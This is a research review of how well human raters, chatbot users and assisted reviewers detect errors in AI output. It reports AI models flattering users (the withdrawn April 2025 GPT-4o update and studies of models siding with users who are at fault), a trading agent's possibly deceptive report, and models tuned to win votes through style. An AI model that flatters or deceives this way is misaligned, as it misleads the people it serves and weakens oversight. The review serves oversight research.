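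The committees succeeded partly because they were cautious. On tasks that named the objects and actions and required only a few steps, they refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet would have carried out, while Sonnet refused only two that they accepted. On safe tasks of the same kind, the committees wrongly refused 15 that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet wrongly refused one that they accepted. The committees therefore caught more unsafe tasks than Sonnet but also raised more false alarms, which may be a sensible trade-off for a robot in a home kitchen.

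The raters also tended to make the same mistakes. If each rater is right 82.9% of the time and mistakes are independent, the majority of three should be right 92% of the time (0.829³ + 3 × 0.829² × 0.171), but it was right 84.7% of the time. Voting helped more in CulturalBench and FACTS, where it added about 10 percentage points. Raters can be wrong in many different ways on these tasks, so two who give the same answer are probably right.

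Across the datasets, agreement within a committee was a weak sign of accuracy. When Shi and colleagues used it to separate correct verdicts from incorrect ones, the AUC-ROC was 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5. A developer who trusted unanimous verdicts would still accept many that every committee member got wrong.

### What AI assistance changed

Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of AI help. In the first, Sonnet suggested up to three answers, each with a short reason, and the rater chose one. The answers appeared in random order, and raters weren't told which one Sonnet had rated most likely. In the second, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the task into smaller questions and answered the ones it was confident about. The rater answered the rest and could change Gemini's answers.

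Help barely changed overall accuracy, which was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with suggested answers and 64.5% with smaller questions. The results look very different when split by whether the helping model got the item right by itself. The figures for items it got right are approximate and derived from other results in the paper.

| Items | Committees without help | Committees with help |
|---|---|---|
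| Sonnet wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Sonnet right | 76.3% | 83.6% |
| Gemini wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Gemini right | 77.7% | 89.2% |

Sonnet was wrong on about 1,370 items. Unassisted committees correctly answered about 500 of these, but committees that saw Sonnet's suggestions correctly answered only about 280. This drop matters more for oversight than the small change in overall accuracy, because a human check is most useful when the model is wrong.

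When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another suggestion on the screen was right, raters chose the right one only 11% of the time on Liar's Bench and 16% on Attune. In one Liar's Bench item, a trading agent received insider tips and mentioned them in a report to its manager. The reference answer was "not deceptive", and all three unassisted raters agreed. All three raters who saw Sonnet's reasons for both answers called the report deceptive, though they were less confident than the unassisted raters.

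The committees also recognised fewer of the detailed unsafe plans when they had help, catching 81.2% with suggested answers and 84.9% with smaller questions, compared with 89.7% without help. Their accuracy on safe plans rose, so the help may have made them more willing to accept plans without changing their ability to recognise danger. Similarly, people in the Moses experiments became more willing to reject questions when asked only to sort them.

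These comparisons are observational, because the researchers collected each condition in a separate study and can't establish that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed. On FACTS, accuracy fell by 26.3 points with suggested answers, probably in part because the assistant had no web search. The fall on items that the model got wrong is more credible, since it appeared with both kinds of help. When Shi and colleagues looked at single raters and weighted each dataset equally, the falls were 12.6 and 10.8 points, with confidence intervals well away from zero.

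Help was most useful where raters probably lacked knowledge. On Diff-Aware, which draws on legislation and medical sources, both kinds of help raised committees' accuracy by more than 30 points.

Splitting a task into smaller questions works particularly poorly for detecting deception. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier study by Xu and colleagues in which this method helped with facts and reading comprehension but failed completely on deception. The smaller questions covered the content of a conversation but not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. In their own study, Shi and colleagues had the model explain how each question served the overall task, but raters still had few questions to answer themselves, since on CulturalBench, for example, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the answers.

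## Ratings by users of deployed chatbots

A chatbot in public use can have a fault that shows only when someone compares many of its replies. One example is sycophancy, the term researchers use for excessive agreement or flattery. Suppose two flatmates quarrel over the washing-up and each asks the same chatbot who was in the right. If it tells both "you were", at least one reply is wrong, but neither flatmate sees the other's reply. Sycophancy is therefore a global error on a larger scale than a contradiction within one document.

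Users of ChatGPT can give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and sometimes choose between two replies. They rate each reply as a whole and see only their own conversations.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, in more detail, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025).

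Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour:

| Check | What it involved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Fixed sets of tasks covering maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good, but no launch test measured sycophancy |
| User ratings | A small group of users tried the new version, and OpenAI looked at their thumbs, choices between replies and usage | Users seemed to like it |
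| Expert testers | Experienced staff spent time talking with the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |

OpenAI followed the users' ratings and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had decided to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

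The testers gave the only warning, and it came from an overall impression formed over many conversations. This is weak evidence against the idea that people are bad at judging wholes. The testers were model designers who knew OpenAI's rules for the model well, not laypeople, and they didn't name the problem. Some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be fine, so outsiders can't estimate their false-alarm rate. It also gives no figures for the user test.

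The update also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. In a made-up example of how a change in weighting can have this effect, two replies each get a main score and a user-feedback score, and training favours the reply with the higher weighted average.

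| Reply | Main score | User feedback | Average with 10% weight on feedback | Average with 30% weight on feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

Neither reply has changed, and neither has any rater's opinion, but at the higher weight training favours flattery.

The two accounts propose different remedies. In the first, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which still depends on what users like. It also promised changes to training and more user testing before launch. In the second, it committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or personality, even if users rate the model well and the only evidence against it is testers' impressions or an indirect measure. It also added tests for sycophancy to its launch process,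 planned an optional early trial for volunteers, and said it would announce even subtle updates.

### Why flattery passes one reply at a time

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 11 AI models endorse what users have done or plan to do. The figures below come from an expanded version published under the same title in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

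On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action in 39% of the replies that took a clear side. The models did so "48% more" on average. This probably means 48 percentage points, since the paper plots it as a difference from the human rate, and would put the models at about 87%.

At these rates, a single endorsement is weak evidence of flattery, because a model is only 2.2 times as likely as a human adviser to give one (0.87/0.39). Ten endorsements in a row are much stronger evidence. If the replies are independent, a model would endorse all ten plans 25% of the time and a human adviser less than 0.01% of the time. But a user who asks about ten plans probably thinks most of them are good, and does not know how often a candid adviser would agree.

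Collecting millions of ratings doesn't automatically solve this problem. Each rating records whether one user liked one reply, so the average measures how much users liked the replies overall. If users like flattery, it raises the average. Detecting the flattery requires counting how often the model endorses users who are in the wrong.

Cheng and colleagues tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had voted that the writer was at fault in every case, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. A forum's vote reflects its users' norms and isn't a trusted answer the way a date or a dose is, but the researchers found similar results when they used crowd workers' judgements instead.

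### How people rate flattering replies

The same researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States to test whether people prefer such replies. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts taken from the forum. They read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour, without learning how the forum had voted. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or critical.

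The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were, on scales from 1 to 7, when the replies were sycophantic.

| Rating | First imagined conflict study (804 people) | Second imagined conflict study (801) | Live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Willingness to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
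| Belief of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

The 2025 preprint reported the first and last of these experiments. The middle one replicated the main result, but the same team ran it and had the same conflicts of interest.

In the live chat, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in quality ratings runs from 0.27 to 0.66. If the two groups were equal in size and their ratings were roughly normally distributed, the standard deviation was about 1.4 points. A randomly chosen rating of the sycophantic chatbot would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the critical one about 59% of the time. One person's rating is therefore weak evidence of which chatbot they used, but in a test with hundreds of users, the sycophantic version would reliably receive the higher average rating.

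In the experiments with imagined conflicts, participants gave higher ratings to the reply that contradicted the forum's consensus. The live chat had no forum consensus to compare replies with, and some of its participants may have been in the right.

Participants often called sycophantic replies "objective", "fair" or "honest", which suggests that many didn't recognise the flattery. One reason may be that part of the fault was an omission, which, like the missing pregnancy warning, gave readers no text to mark as wrong. Sycophantic replies mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view.

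A warm, informal tone made no significant difference to the quality ratings in the first experiment, so friendliness doesn't explain the preference for the sycophantic model. The researchers didn't include a neutral condition because participants often took neutral replies as approval, so the higher ratings could come from a dislike of being criticised as much as from a liking for flattery. A developer who compares average ratings would favour the sycophantic model in either case.

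These results also cast some doubt on long-term satisfaction as a remedy. Participants were more willing to return to the sycophantic adviser, so a company that measured repeat visits could reward the same behaviour. But participants reported their intentions after a single session, and people might tire of constant agreement after a month.

### Length, formatting and tone in public votes

Chatbot Arena, whose users' votes helped train one of the models in the study by Wen and colleagues, ranks models by people's choices between two anonymous replies. LMSYS, the team behind the site, estimated how much these choices depend on presentation in *Does style matter?* (2024).

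The rankings use the Bradley–Terry model, which calculates the chance that model A beats model B from the difference between their strengths, *s*_A − *s*_B. The Elo formula in Wu and Aji's experiment has the same form, but uses 10^(−*d*/400) where Bradley–Terry uses e^(−(*s*_A − *s*_B)).

To separate style from strength, LMSYS added terms to *s*_A − *s*_B for differences in length and in the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. It measured each difference in proportion to the total, as (A − B)/(A + B), so a 20-token difference counts as 0.02 between replies of 520 and 500 tokens but 0.33 between replies of 40 and 20. LMSYS then rescaled the differences to make their effects comparable.

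Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual after such rescaling, a reply one unit longer would win 56% of votes between equally strong models. When the team left out length, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent appeal of lists was due to the length of the replies that contained them.

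These are modest effects on a single vote, but they moved some models a long way in the rankings, where many competitors had similar scores:

| Model | Original rank | Rank after controlling for length and formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

The correction assumes that changing only the presentation would have changed users' votes. LMSYS acknowledges that it can't establish this from the data. A reply that explains its reasoning is longer and may also be better, in which case the correction discounts some of its quality. Wu and Aji's experiment is stronger evidence on this point because they controlled the length and the errors themselves.

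A later analysis by Arena, as the site is now known, also looked at tone and emoji, using a language model to classify the tone of replies. Very positive replies won 64% of the time against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. These win rates don't account for differences between models, so the models that wrote more positive replies may have been better in other ways.

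An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in Arena's rankings after the site corrected for tone and formatting. Arena had described that version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The fall suggests that part of the model's success came from style, which gives developers a reason to study what voters like.

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site stopped correcting its search ranking for style by default in August 2025, because style affected votes on search results differently. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. It found that these voters favoured the reply on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. The site now corrects for both biases.

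None of these corrections measures whether a reply agrees with the user. Tone is a poor proxy for agreement, because people in experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred replies that agreed with them whether the wording was warm or neutral. A ranking corrected for style could therefore still reward sycophancy.

### Who rates, and what they respond to

Users choose when to rate a reply, which can badly distort measured approval. Suppose 1,000 people receive a flattering reply, of whom 700 are pleased and 300 uneasy. If 5% of the pleased users press thumbs-up and 2% of the uneasy ones press thumbs-down, the company sees 35 positive ratings and 6 negative ones, or 85% approval. If instead 2% of the pleased users and 5% of the uneasy ones rate the reply, approval is 48%, although opinions are the same. Comparing two versions of a model removes this distortion only if both versions prompt the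 same kinds of people to rate.

The ratings also come with no trusted answer to check them against. A thumbs-down can mean that a user noticed a wrong dose or disliked fair criticism of their business plan. A user who gives a flattering reply a thumbs-up may have missed the flattery, or noticed and enjoyed it. Neither OpenAI nor Cheng and colleagues asked people to look for sycophancy, so low detection isn't the only explanation for the high ratings.

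Some users recognised the problem with GPT-4o. OpenAI monitored user feedback, among other signals, over the weekend after the launch, and thanked people who had spoken up. These users needed no special training to notice a pattern in the model's behaviour, and they could describe it in their own words, which a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating doesn't allow. But with 500 million weekly users, even one complaint per 100,000 people would produce 5,000 complaints, so the public reaction doesn't show that a typical user noticed.

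Developers can also study what users do after a reply, such as correcting a mistake, but these records can be misread too. Until September 2026, one of Arena's scores for AI agents counted only whether a model fixed a mistake immediately after a user pointed it out. A model that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to score well, and one that made none earned no credit. Arena now scores every turn it can judge and penalizes a model more heavily when users have to repeat a correction, but users still won't correct mistakes they don't notice.

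## What task design and rater training change

Developers can't choose which users press thumbs-up, but they can choose and train paid raters, redesign the rating form, add more raters or give them an AI assistant. Researchers have tried all of these, but many measured success by how much raters agreed, and only some could check the ratings against a known answer.

### A few minutes of training

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested whether brief training helps crowd workers tell a language model's text from a person's. Each worker read five passages of one type (stories, local news or recipes), each at least 100 words long, and judged whether a person or the model wrote each one. Without training, workers were right 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing, when it was the larger GPT-3.

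New workers then judged the same GPT-3 and human texts after one of three kinds of training. One group read instructions to look for repetition and false statements and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style. Another group practised on three examples and saw the answer and an explanation after each. The third group practised on three pairs, each made up of a human text and a machine text with the same opening.

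| Training | Correct | Machine texts recognised | Human texts mistaken for machine texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 36% | About 36% |
| Instructions | 52% | 39% | About 35% |
| Examples | 55% | 50% | About 39% |
| Pairs | 53% | 50% | About 45% |

The last column is an estimate from the study's other figures, given that about half of the texts were machine-written.

Only training with examples made a statistically significant difference, and only when Clark and colleagues combined the results for all three kinds of text. Workers trained with examples recognised more machine texts with few extra false alarms, so they had become better at telling machine text from human text. Those trained with pairs recognised about as many machine texts, but largely because they had become more inclined to label any text as machine-written.

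The training with examples changed what workers looked at more than it changed their accuracy. In samples of their explanations, the share of remarks about content rose from 25% to 50%, while the share about form fell from 47% to 33%. Agreement among workers stayed close to zero (Krippendorff's alpha was at most 0.11 in any group), and the groups that agreed more were not more accurate.

Workers struggled partly because they underestimated the model. One read a GPT-3 story about a pirate who would rather be at home with his wife and son, and decided that a person must have written it because a machine wouldn't understand such a wish.

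### Hundreds of rounds of practice

In *RoFT* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2020), players see a text one sentence at a time. A person wrote the opening, and at some point a language model takes over. Players earn five points for stopping at the first machine-written sentence, one point fewer for each sentence they are late, and nothing if they stop too early. The game then reveals the right answer, so players can learn from each round.

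Two hundred crowd workers who each played at least ten rounds didn't improve noticeably from the first round to the tenth, even with immediate feedback. They received the same pay whether they were right or wrong, so they had little reason to learn.

The same team then recruited students from two sections of a university course on artificial intelligence for *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022). One section played for 30 minutes for a fixed amount of course credit. The other received a detailed guide to typical model errors, with annotated examples, and earned credit in proportion to its points. Scores rose with the number of rounds played in the second section (a correlation of 0.42) but not in the first (−0.06).

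People can therefore get better at this task, but the comparison doesn't show what made the difference. The second section had both the guide and an incentive to try. It probably also practised much more, since full credit required 500 points, or about 240 rounds at the study's average of 2.08 points a round. In a survey afterwards, having read the guide was the best predictor of a student's score, though keen students may have been more likely to read it.

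These students were also an unusual group of laypeople, and most of the text came from GPT-2. They found the exact boundary 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% for random guesses.

### Machine text is not the same as faulty text

Identifying machine-written text is a convenient task for studying training because the right answer is always known. It is only a partial substitute for finding errors, because both models and people can write text with or without mistakes. A worker can answer correctly by recognising a model's bland style without finding any error, or by deciding that a person wrote a passage, even if they overlook a wrong dose in it.

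The reasons students gave for their choices suggest some overlap between the skills. Students averaged between 2.53 and 2.57 points when they stopped because a sentence was irrelevant, defied common sense or contradicted an earlier sentence, compared with 1.78 when they stopped because of bad grammar. Citing faults in content was therefore associated with better detection, although nobody checked whether the faults were real.

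Students also found recipes easier than stories or news. Dugan and colleagues suggest this is because each recipe started with its ingredients. If a later step said to mix in cream, the reader could quickly check whether cream was on the list. A contradiction between distant parts of a text is easier to find when one part is a list that the reader knows to consult.

In one test, recognizing machine-written text and finding errors may have required different skills. Instead of switching to a language model's text, some news stories switched to a different, randomly chosen news story. Dugan and colleagues expected this switch to be trivially easy to spot, but students averaged only 2.75 points out of 5. Some may have missed the change of subject. Others may have noticed it and kept reading because the new sentences were also written by a journalist and sounded like it. The gains from training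 in these experiments are therefore weak evidence that the same training would help people find errors.

### Selecting raters with a test

A developer can also look for people who already rate well. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, tested 200 US-based crowd workers who had completed more than 1,000 tasks and had an approval rate of at least 99%. After some training, the workers read three documents, each with a summary, and answered yes-or-no questions about six qualities, such as whether the summary was faithful to the document and whether it captured the main points.

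Only 26 workers passed an attention check and matched the researchers' answers with at most one mistake. They could then do about another hour of rating. Twelve completed it, and finding each of those twelve cost about $43.

The researchers then gave them a new task, scoring from 1 to 5 how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Eight of the 12 finished it, and their alpha was 0.534, compared with 0.080 for 276 workers who had only met the basic requirements. Evidently, a near-perfect approval rate on the platform did not guarantee careful rating.

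The gain in agreement is large, but Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that the selected workers' scores were accurate. On a sample of 50 questions, the correlation between their scores and those of experts was 0.03. The confidence interval runs from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true correlation could be substantial. But GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts' on the same sample, so the experts' scores weren't just noise. The selected workers' scores correlated significantly with those of workers recruited separately through a commercial service. Both groups may have shared an understanding of the task that the experts didn't have.

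Zhang and colleagues also tried software that estimates each worker's competence from everyone's answers. Its strictest setting raised alpha to 0.754, but the remaining workers covered only 18 of the 30 tasks. Some increase in alpha is expected, because the software selects workers partly for agreeing with others. The selected workers' correlation with the experts, apparently measured at a looser setting, was 0.10, with a similarly wide interval.

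### Attention checks and over-marking

An attention check is an item so easy that anyone who reads it should get it right. In *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025), 124 crowd workers marked errors in short promotional texts that a language model had written from hotel descriptions. Each worker reviewed eight texts and two attention checks, one of which advertised views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai.

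The workers were native English speakers with good records on the platform, and they could see the hotel description as they worked. The researchers had tested the instructions in three pilot studies and offered a bonus for passing. Only 24% of workers passed both checks. If the checks were equally hard and independent, about half of the workers passed each one. This is a poor result for span annotation because the error in the Dubai text is blatant, local and easy to check.

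Many workers also marked too much. Experts from the hotel-booking company examined 60 of the marks and found no real error in 32. The problem was worse with longer descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in the description marked it as false, although the instructions encouraged them to use the browser's search function.

False marks were more of a problem in the longer descriptions, but agreement between two groups of workers did not reveal this. Their marks overlapped more on the longer descriptions (F1 of 0.34) than on the shorter ones (0.28).

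For an earlier dataset of the same kind, workers judged whether a whole text contained an error, without marking it. About two thirds of them passed a single attention check, which contained a very prominent made-up detail. When workers had to mark errors, roughly half passed each check. The workers and checks were different, and a worker can pass a whole-text check by luck, but these results do not suggest that marking errors is easier for laypeople.

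Removing people who fail such checks doesn't always improve the remaining ratings. In the first RoFT study, about a quarter of the workers failed, and removing them raised the rate at which two workers chose the same sentence only from 18.3% to 18.6%. But in Zhang and colleagues' qualification task, removing the 31% who failed raised average alpha from 0.25 to 0.41. Checks can remove people who aren't reading, but they don't help careful readers find the errors they miss.

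### Two translations side by side

Changes to the rating form have mostly come from translation research. In ESA, for example, raters mark errors and then give a score. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators use three formats: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two translations without marking anything. The same three translators judged each text in every format.

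The researchers converted all results into the same kind of verdict (first translation better, second better, or equal) before calculating alpha.

| Format | Alpha, Chinese–English | Alpha, English–German | Time per translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 | Baseline |
| Marking two side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 | About 20% more |
| Choosing the better one | 0.238 | 0.240 | About 60% less |

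Song and colleagues acknowledge that the gains in agreement are not significant. But in the last row, translators who rated holistically, by only choosing between two translations, agreed at least as well as those who marked every error in one translation at a time, and took less than half as long.

The clearest benefit of showing translators two translations side by side was that they marked errors more consistently. When two translations contain the same error, a rater should mark it in both. Translators who saw one translation at a time marked these errors consistently in only 27% of cases for Chinese–English and 45% for English–German. With the translations side by side, they did so in 68% and 79%. They also became more consistent across translations they hadn't seen together, by about 20 percentage points in each language pair.

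Part of this may be copying, because a translator who marks a phrase on the left will look for it on the right. That makes the comparison between the two systems fairer, but the translator would copy a mistaken mark just as easily.

There is some evidence that translators also found more of the serious errors. In Chinese–English, major errors of meaning rose from 2,120 to 3,027, even though total marks fell from 13,275 to 9,779. Some of the increase came from translators putting the same error in a different category, but when Song and colleagues reviewed 50 segments from one system, many of the errors of meaning were ones nobody had marked in the earlier format. The earlier marks were from 2023 and the later ones from 2024, so the translators may have gained experience in between.

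An example in the paper suggests that a second version helps because the contrast draws attention to mistakes. One translation uses "new crown epidemic", a literal rendering of the Chinese name for Covid-19, while the one beside it has "pre-coronavirus levels".

The same should apply to some omissions. If a patient reads two answers about methotrexate and only one warns about pregnancy, they can see that the other leaves something out. The comparison won't help if neither mentions pregnancy, and two answers from similar models may well have the same gap. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing outputs side by side might raise agreement more among crowd workers than among professionals, but they didn't test this.

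### Revising earlier marks

Another change is to give raters a text that is already marked. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators received marked translations and could delete, change or add marks. The original marks came from the same translator, a colleague or an AI system, but the translators didn't know which. The table gives the results as percentages of the original marks, with ranges for the two language pairs.

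| Source of the first marks | Kept | Changed | Deleted | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same translator | 81–83% | 6–8% | 10–11% | 30–41% |
| Another translator | 62–67% | 12–13% | 21–25% | 55–59% |
| AI system | 48% | 23–28% | 25–29% | 174–202% |

The first row shows how incomplete a single reading is, even though the translators were professionals who did this work regularly. A translator who made 100 marks in Chinese–English would, on returning to them, delete about 11 and add 30, for a total of 119. The first reading therefore caught 75% of the errors the translator eventually marked. The figure for English–German is 69%.

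Raters who review someone else's error marks may accept false ones. To measure this, Riley and colleagues planted marks on one or two random words that none of the three translators had considered wrong, and labelled each a major error. On average, translators left 13% of these marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. The medians were lower, at 9% and 14%, because a few translators kept many more of the marks than the rest. One English–German translator kept 79%.

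This measures how readily a rater believes something is wrong, and a developer could use it to decide who should revise marks. It doesn't measure how well raters find real errors, because the researchers planted false marks rather than mistakes in the translations.

Riley and colleagues tested whether revision improves error marks by comparing translators who had never seen each other's work. For one such pair in Chinese–English, the overlap between their marks (F1) rose from 0.31 in the first round to 0.36 after both had revised. In English–German, it rose from 0.32 to 0.39. Agreement on which of two translations was better also rose, from 0.53 to 0.57 in Chinese–English and from 0.57 to 0.66 in English–German.

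Since these translators couldn't have influenced each other, Riley and colleagues take the increase as a sign of better quality. That is reasonable but not conclusive, because revised texts have more marks, so more of them will overlap by chance. Chance overlap doesn't easily explain the better agreement on rankings, but two people can also independently become stricter about the same harmless phrases.

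### Reasons and quotations

Asking raters to explain a judgement might make them read more carefully, but a general explanation is easy to fake. In the first RoFT study, players had to say why they thought a sentence was machine-written. Many reused their comments, and about 3,000 answers contained only some 1,200 distinct comments. A remark such as "not relevant to preceding sentences" fits almost any text.

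If a form requires raters to quote the text, it is harder to fill in without reading the text, and another person can check the judgement quickly. Such a form combines an overall verdict with something close to span annotation. But it can't help much with omissions, because there is no text to quote, and in Ought's experiment accurate quotations often misled judges who hadn't read the rest of the review. The RoFT comments show only that raters who are asked for a reason don't necessarily give a considered one.

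### Combining several raters

Hiring more raters is the simplest change. Its effect on scores follows from the Spearman–Brown formula. If *r* is the reliability of one rater's scores, meaning the share of their variation that other raters of the same kind would reproduce, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Suppose one rater has a reliability of 0.3. The average of three raters' scores then has a reliability of 0.9/1.6 = 0.56, and the average of nine has 2.7/3.4 = 0.79. Averaging partly cancels out the raters' individual quirks but keeps whatever they have in common.

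The formula can overestimate the reliability of real crowds. When Zhang and colleagues grouped their unselected workers in fives and took each group's median score, alpha rose from 0.080 to 0.188. If 0.080 is treated as the reliability of one worker, the formula predicts 0.30 for an average of five. The gap has several possible explanations, including the use of medians instead of averages and the small sample of 20 workers per task. By the same formula, it would take about 13 unselected workers to match the reliability of one selected worker.

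The calculation is different for marks because raters can combine their lists. Suppose each of three raters independently finds 40% of the errors in a text. The chance that all three miss an error is 0.6³ = 0.22, so together they find 78%. But their false alarms add up too. The table assumes a text of 100 sentences, 10 of which contain errors, and raters who each wrongly flag 5% of the correct sentences.

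| Which sentences count as flagged | Errors found (of 10) | False alarms (of 90) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater's | 4.0 | 4.5 | 47% |
| Flagged by any of three | 7.8 | 12.8 | 38% |
| Flagged by at least two of three | 3.5 | 0.7 | 84% |

Keeping every flag nearly doubles the number of errors found but almost triples the false alarms. Requiring two flags removes most false alarms but finds fewer errors than a single rater would. Keeping every flag makes sense if an expert will review each flagged sentence, as might happen with medical advice.

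Both calculations fail when raters all miss the same errors. Suppose five of the ten errors are wrong drug doses, which none of the raters can recognise, and each rater finds 80% of the other five. Each still finds 40% of all errors, but the three together find only about 50%, and adding similar raters won't raise that above 50%. Adding one pharmacist would help more than adding ten laypeople. If raters also share false alarms, for example because they all doubt a correct but surprising fact, requiring two flags won't remove them.

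With scores, a shared bias is harder to notice because reliability keeps improving. Suppose 10% of the variation in one rater's scores reflects the accuracy of the answers, 20% reflects a liking for confident prose that all raters share, and 70% is individual noise.

| Raters | Reliability | Share of variation due to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 19% |
| 9 | 0.79 | 26% |
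| Unlimited | 1.00 | 33% |

Averaging more ratings gives a more precise measure of what the raters like, but two thirds of that preference is still for confident prose. Real raters also share mistakes, which is why majority votes on the robot's plans helped so little in the safety tests by Shi and colleagues.

### AI critics

An AI assistant might detect errors that people tend to miss. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to review programs written by ChatGPT. Its reviews quote parts of the program and explain what is wrong with them.

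In one example, a program is supposed to open only files in a folder called "/safedir". It checks whether the file's location starts with those characters, so a file in "/safedir2" would also pass. CriticGPT flagged that users could exploit this. The error is in one line, but a reader needs some knowledge of security to see why it matters.

To create errors with known locations, contractors at OpenAI inserted subtle bugs into programs and described each one. They also checked that an AI critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts, although the researchers didn't strictly enforce this. Other contractors then reviewed the altered programs without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program.

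CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, when asked to review the code, both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' results mainly to their short reviews, which raised fewer points, then to gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliar Python libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs.

The AI critics also raised more false or trivial criticisms than people did. The more points a review made, the more likely it was to include the real bug, and also an imaginary one. The researchers could adjust this balance. Their software generated 28 candidate reviews and chose the one with the highest value of

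predicted quality + *λ* × number of quoted passages,

where a larger *λ* favours longer reviews. McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance would produce the best training data.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's review caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false criticisms. They often deleted its comments but seldom added any, so they mainly helped by removing false alarms. That task suits people who recognise errors more easily than they find them.

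The researchers also tried the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which didn't involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor who saw its criticism lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. In a separate test without criticisms, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. The contractors may also have believed some false criticisms, since the answers had no planted errors to check them against.

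These results are for fairly short programs. McAleese and colleagues note that real bugs can be spread across many lines and that they didn't investigate such cases, so the experiment provides little evidence about global errors. They also didn't test whether better reviews lead to a better model, because training one with and without critics would have been too expensive.

Riley and colleagues later tested AI help with marking translations. Translators who started from an AI system's marks agreed better with the revised human marks than those who started without any, in all but one comparison, which was a tie. They also worked 12% faster in Chinese–English and 2% faster in English–German. The AI systems had marked far fewer errors than people do, so the translators still had to do most of the searching themselves, which may have kept them from relying on the AI too much. In the 2026 study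 by Shi and colleagues, laypeople with AI help did worse than unassisted ones on items the AI got wrong.

### Which changes raised accuracy

The next table separates effects on accuracy, which researchers tested against known answers, from effects on agreement.

| Change | Effect on accuracy | Effect on agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on three examples | 50% to 55% at recognising machine text | Remained close to zero |
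| Long practice with a guide and credit for points | Scores at recognising machine text rose | Not compared |
| AI critics for code | More planted bugs caught than by people alone, with more false criticisms | Not compared |
| Majority vote of three | From no gain to about 10 points in safety tests | Not compared |
| Qualification test | No demonstrated match with experts | Alpha of 0.534, compared with 0.080 |
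| Removing people who fail attention checks | Not tested | Unchanged in one study, higher in another |
| Marking side by side | Not tested | Slightly higher, and marks much more consistent |
| Revising earlier marks | Not tested | Higher |
| Starting from AI marks | Not tested | Higher in nearly all comparisons |

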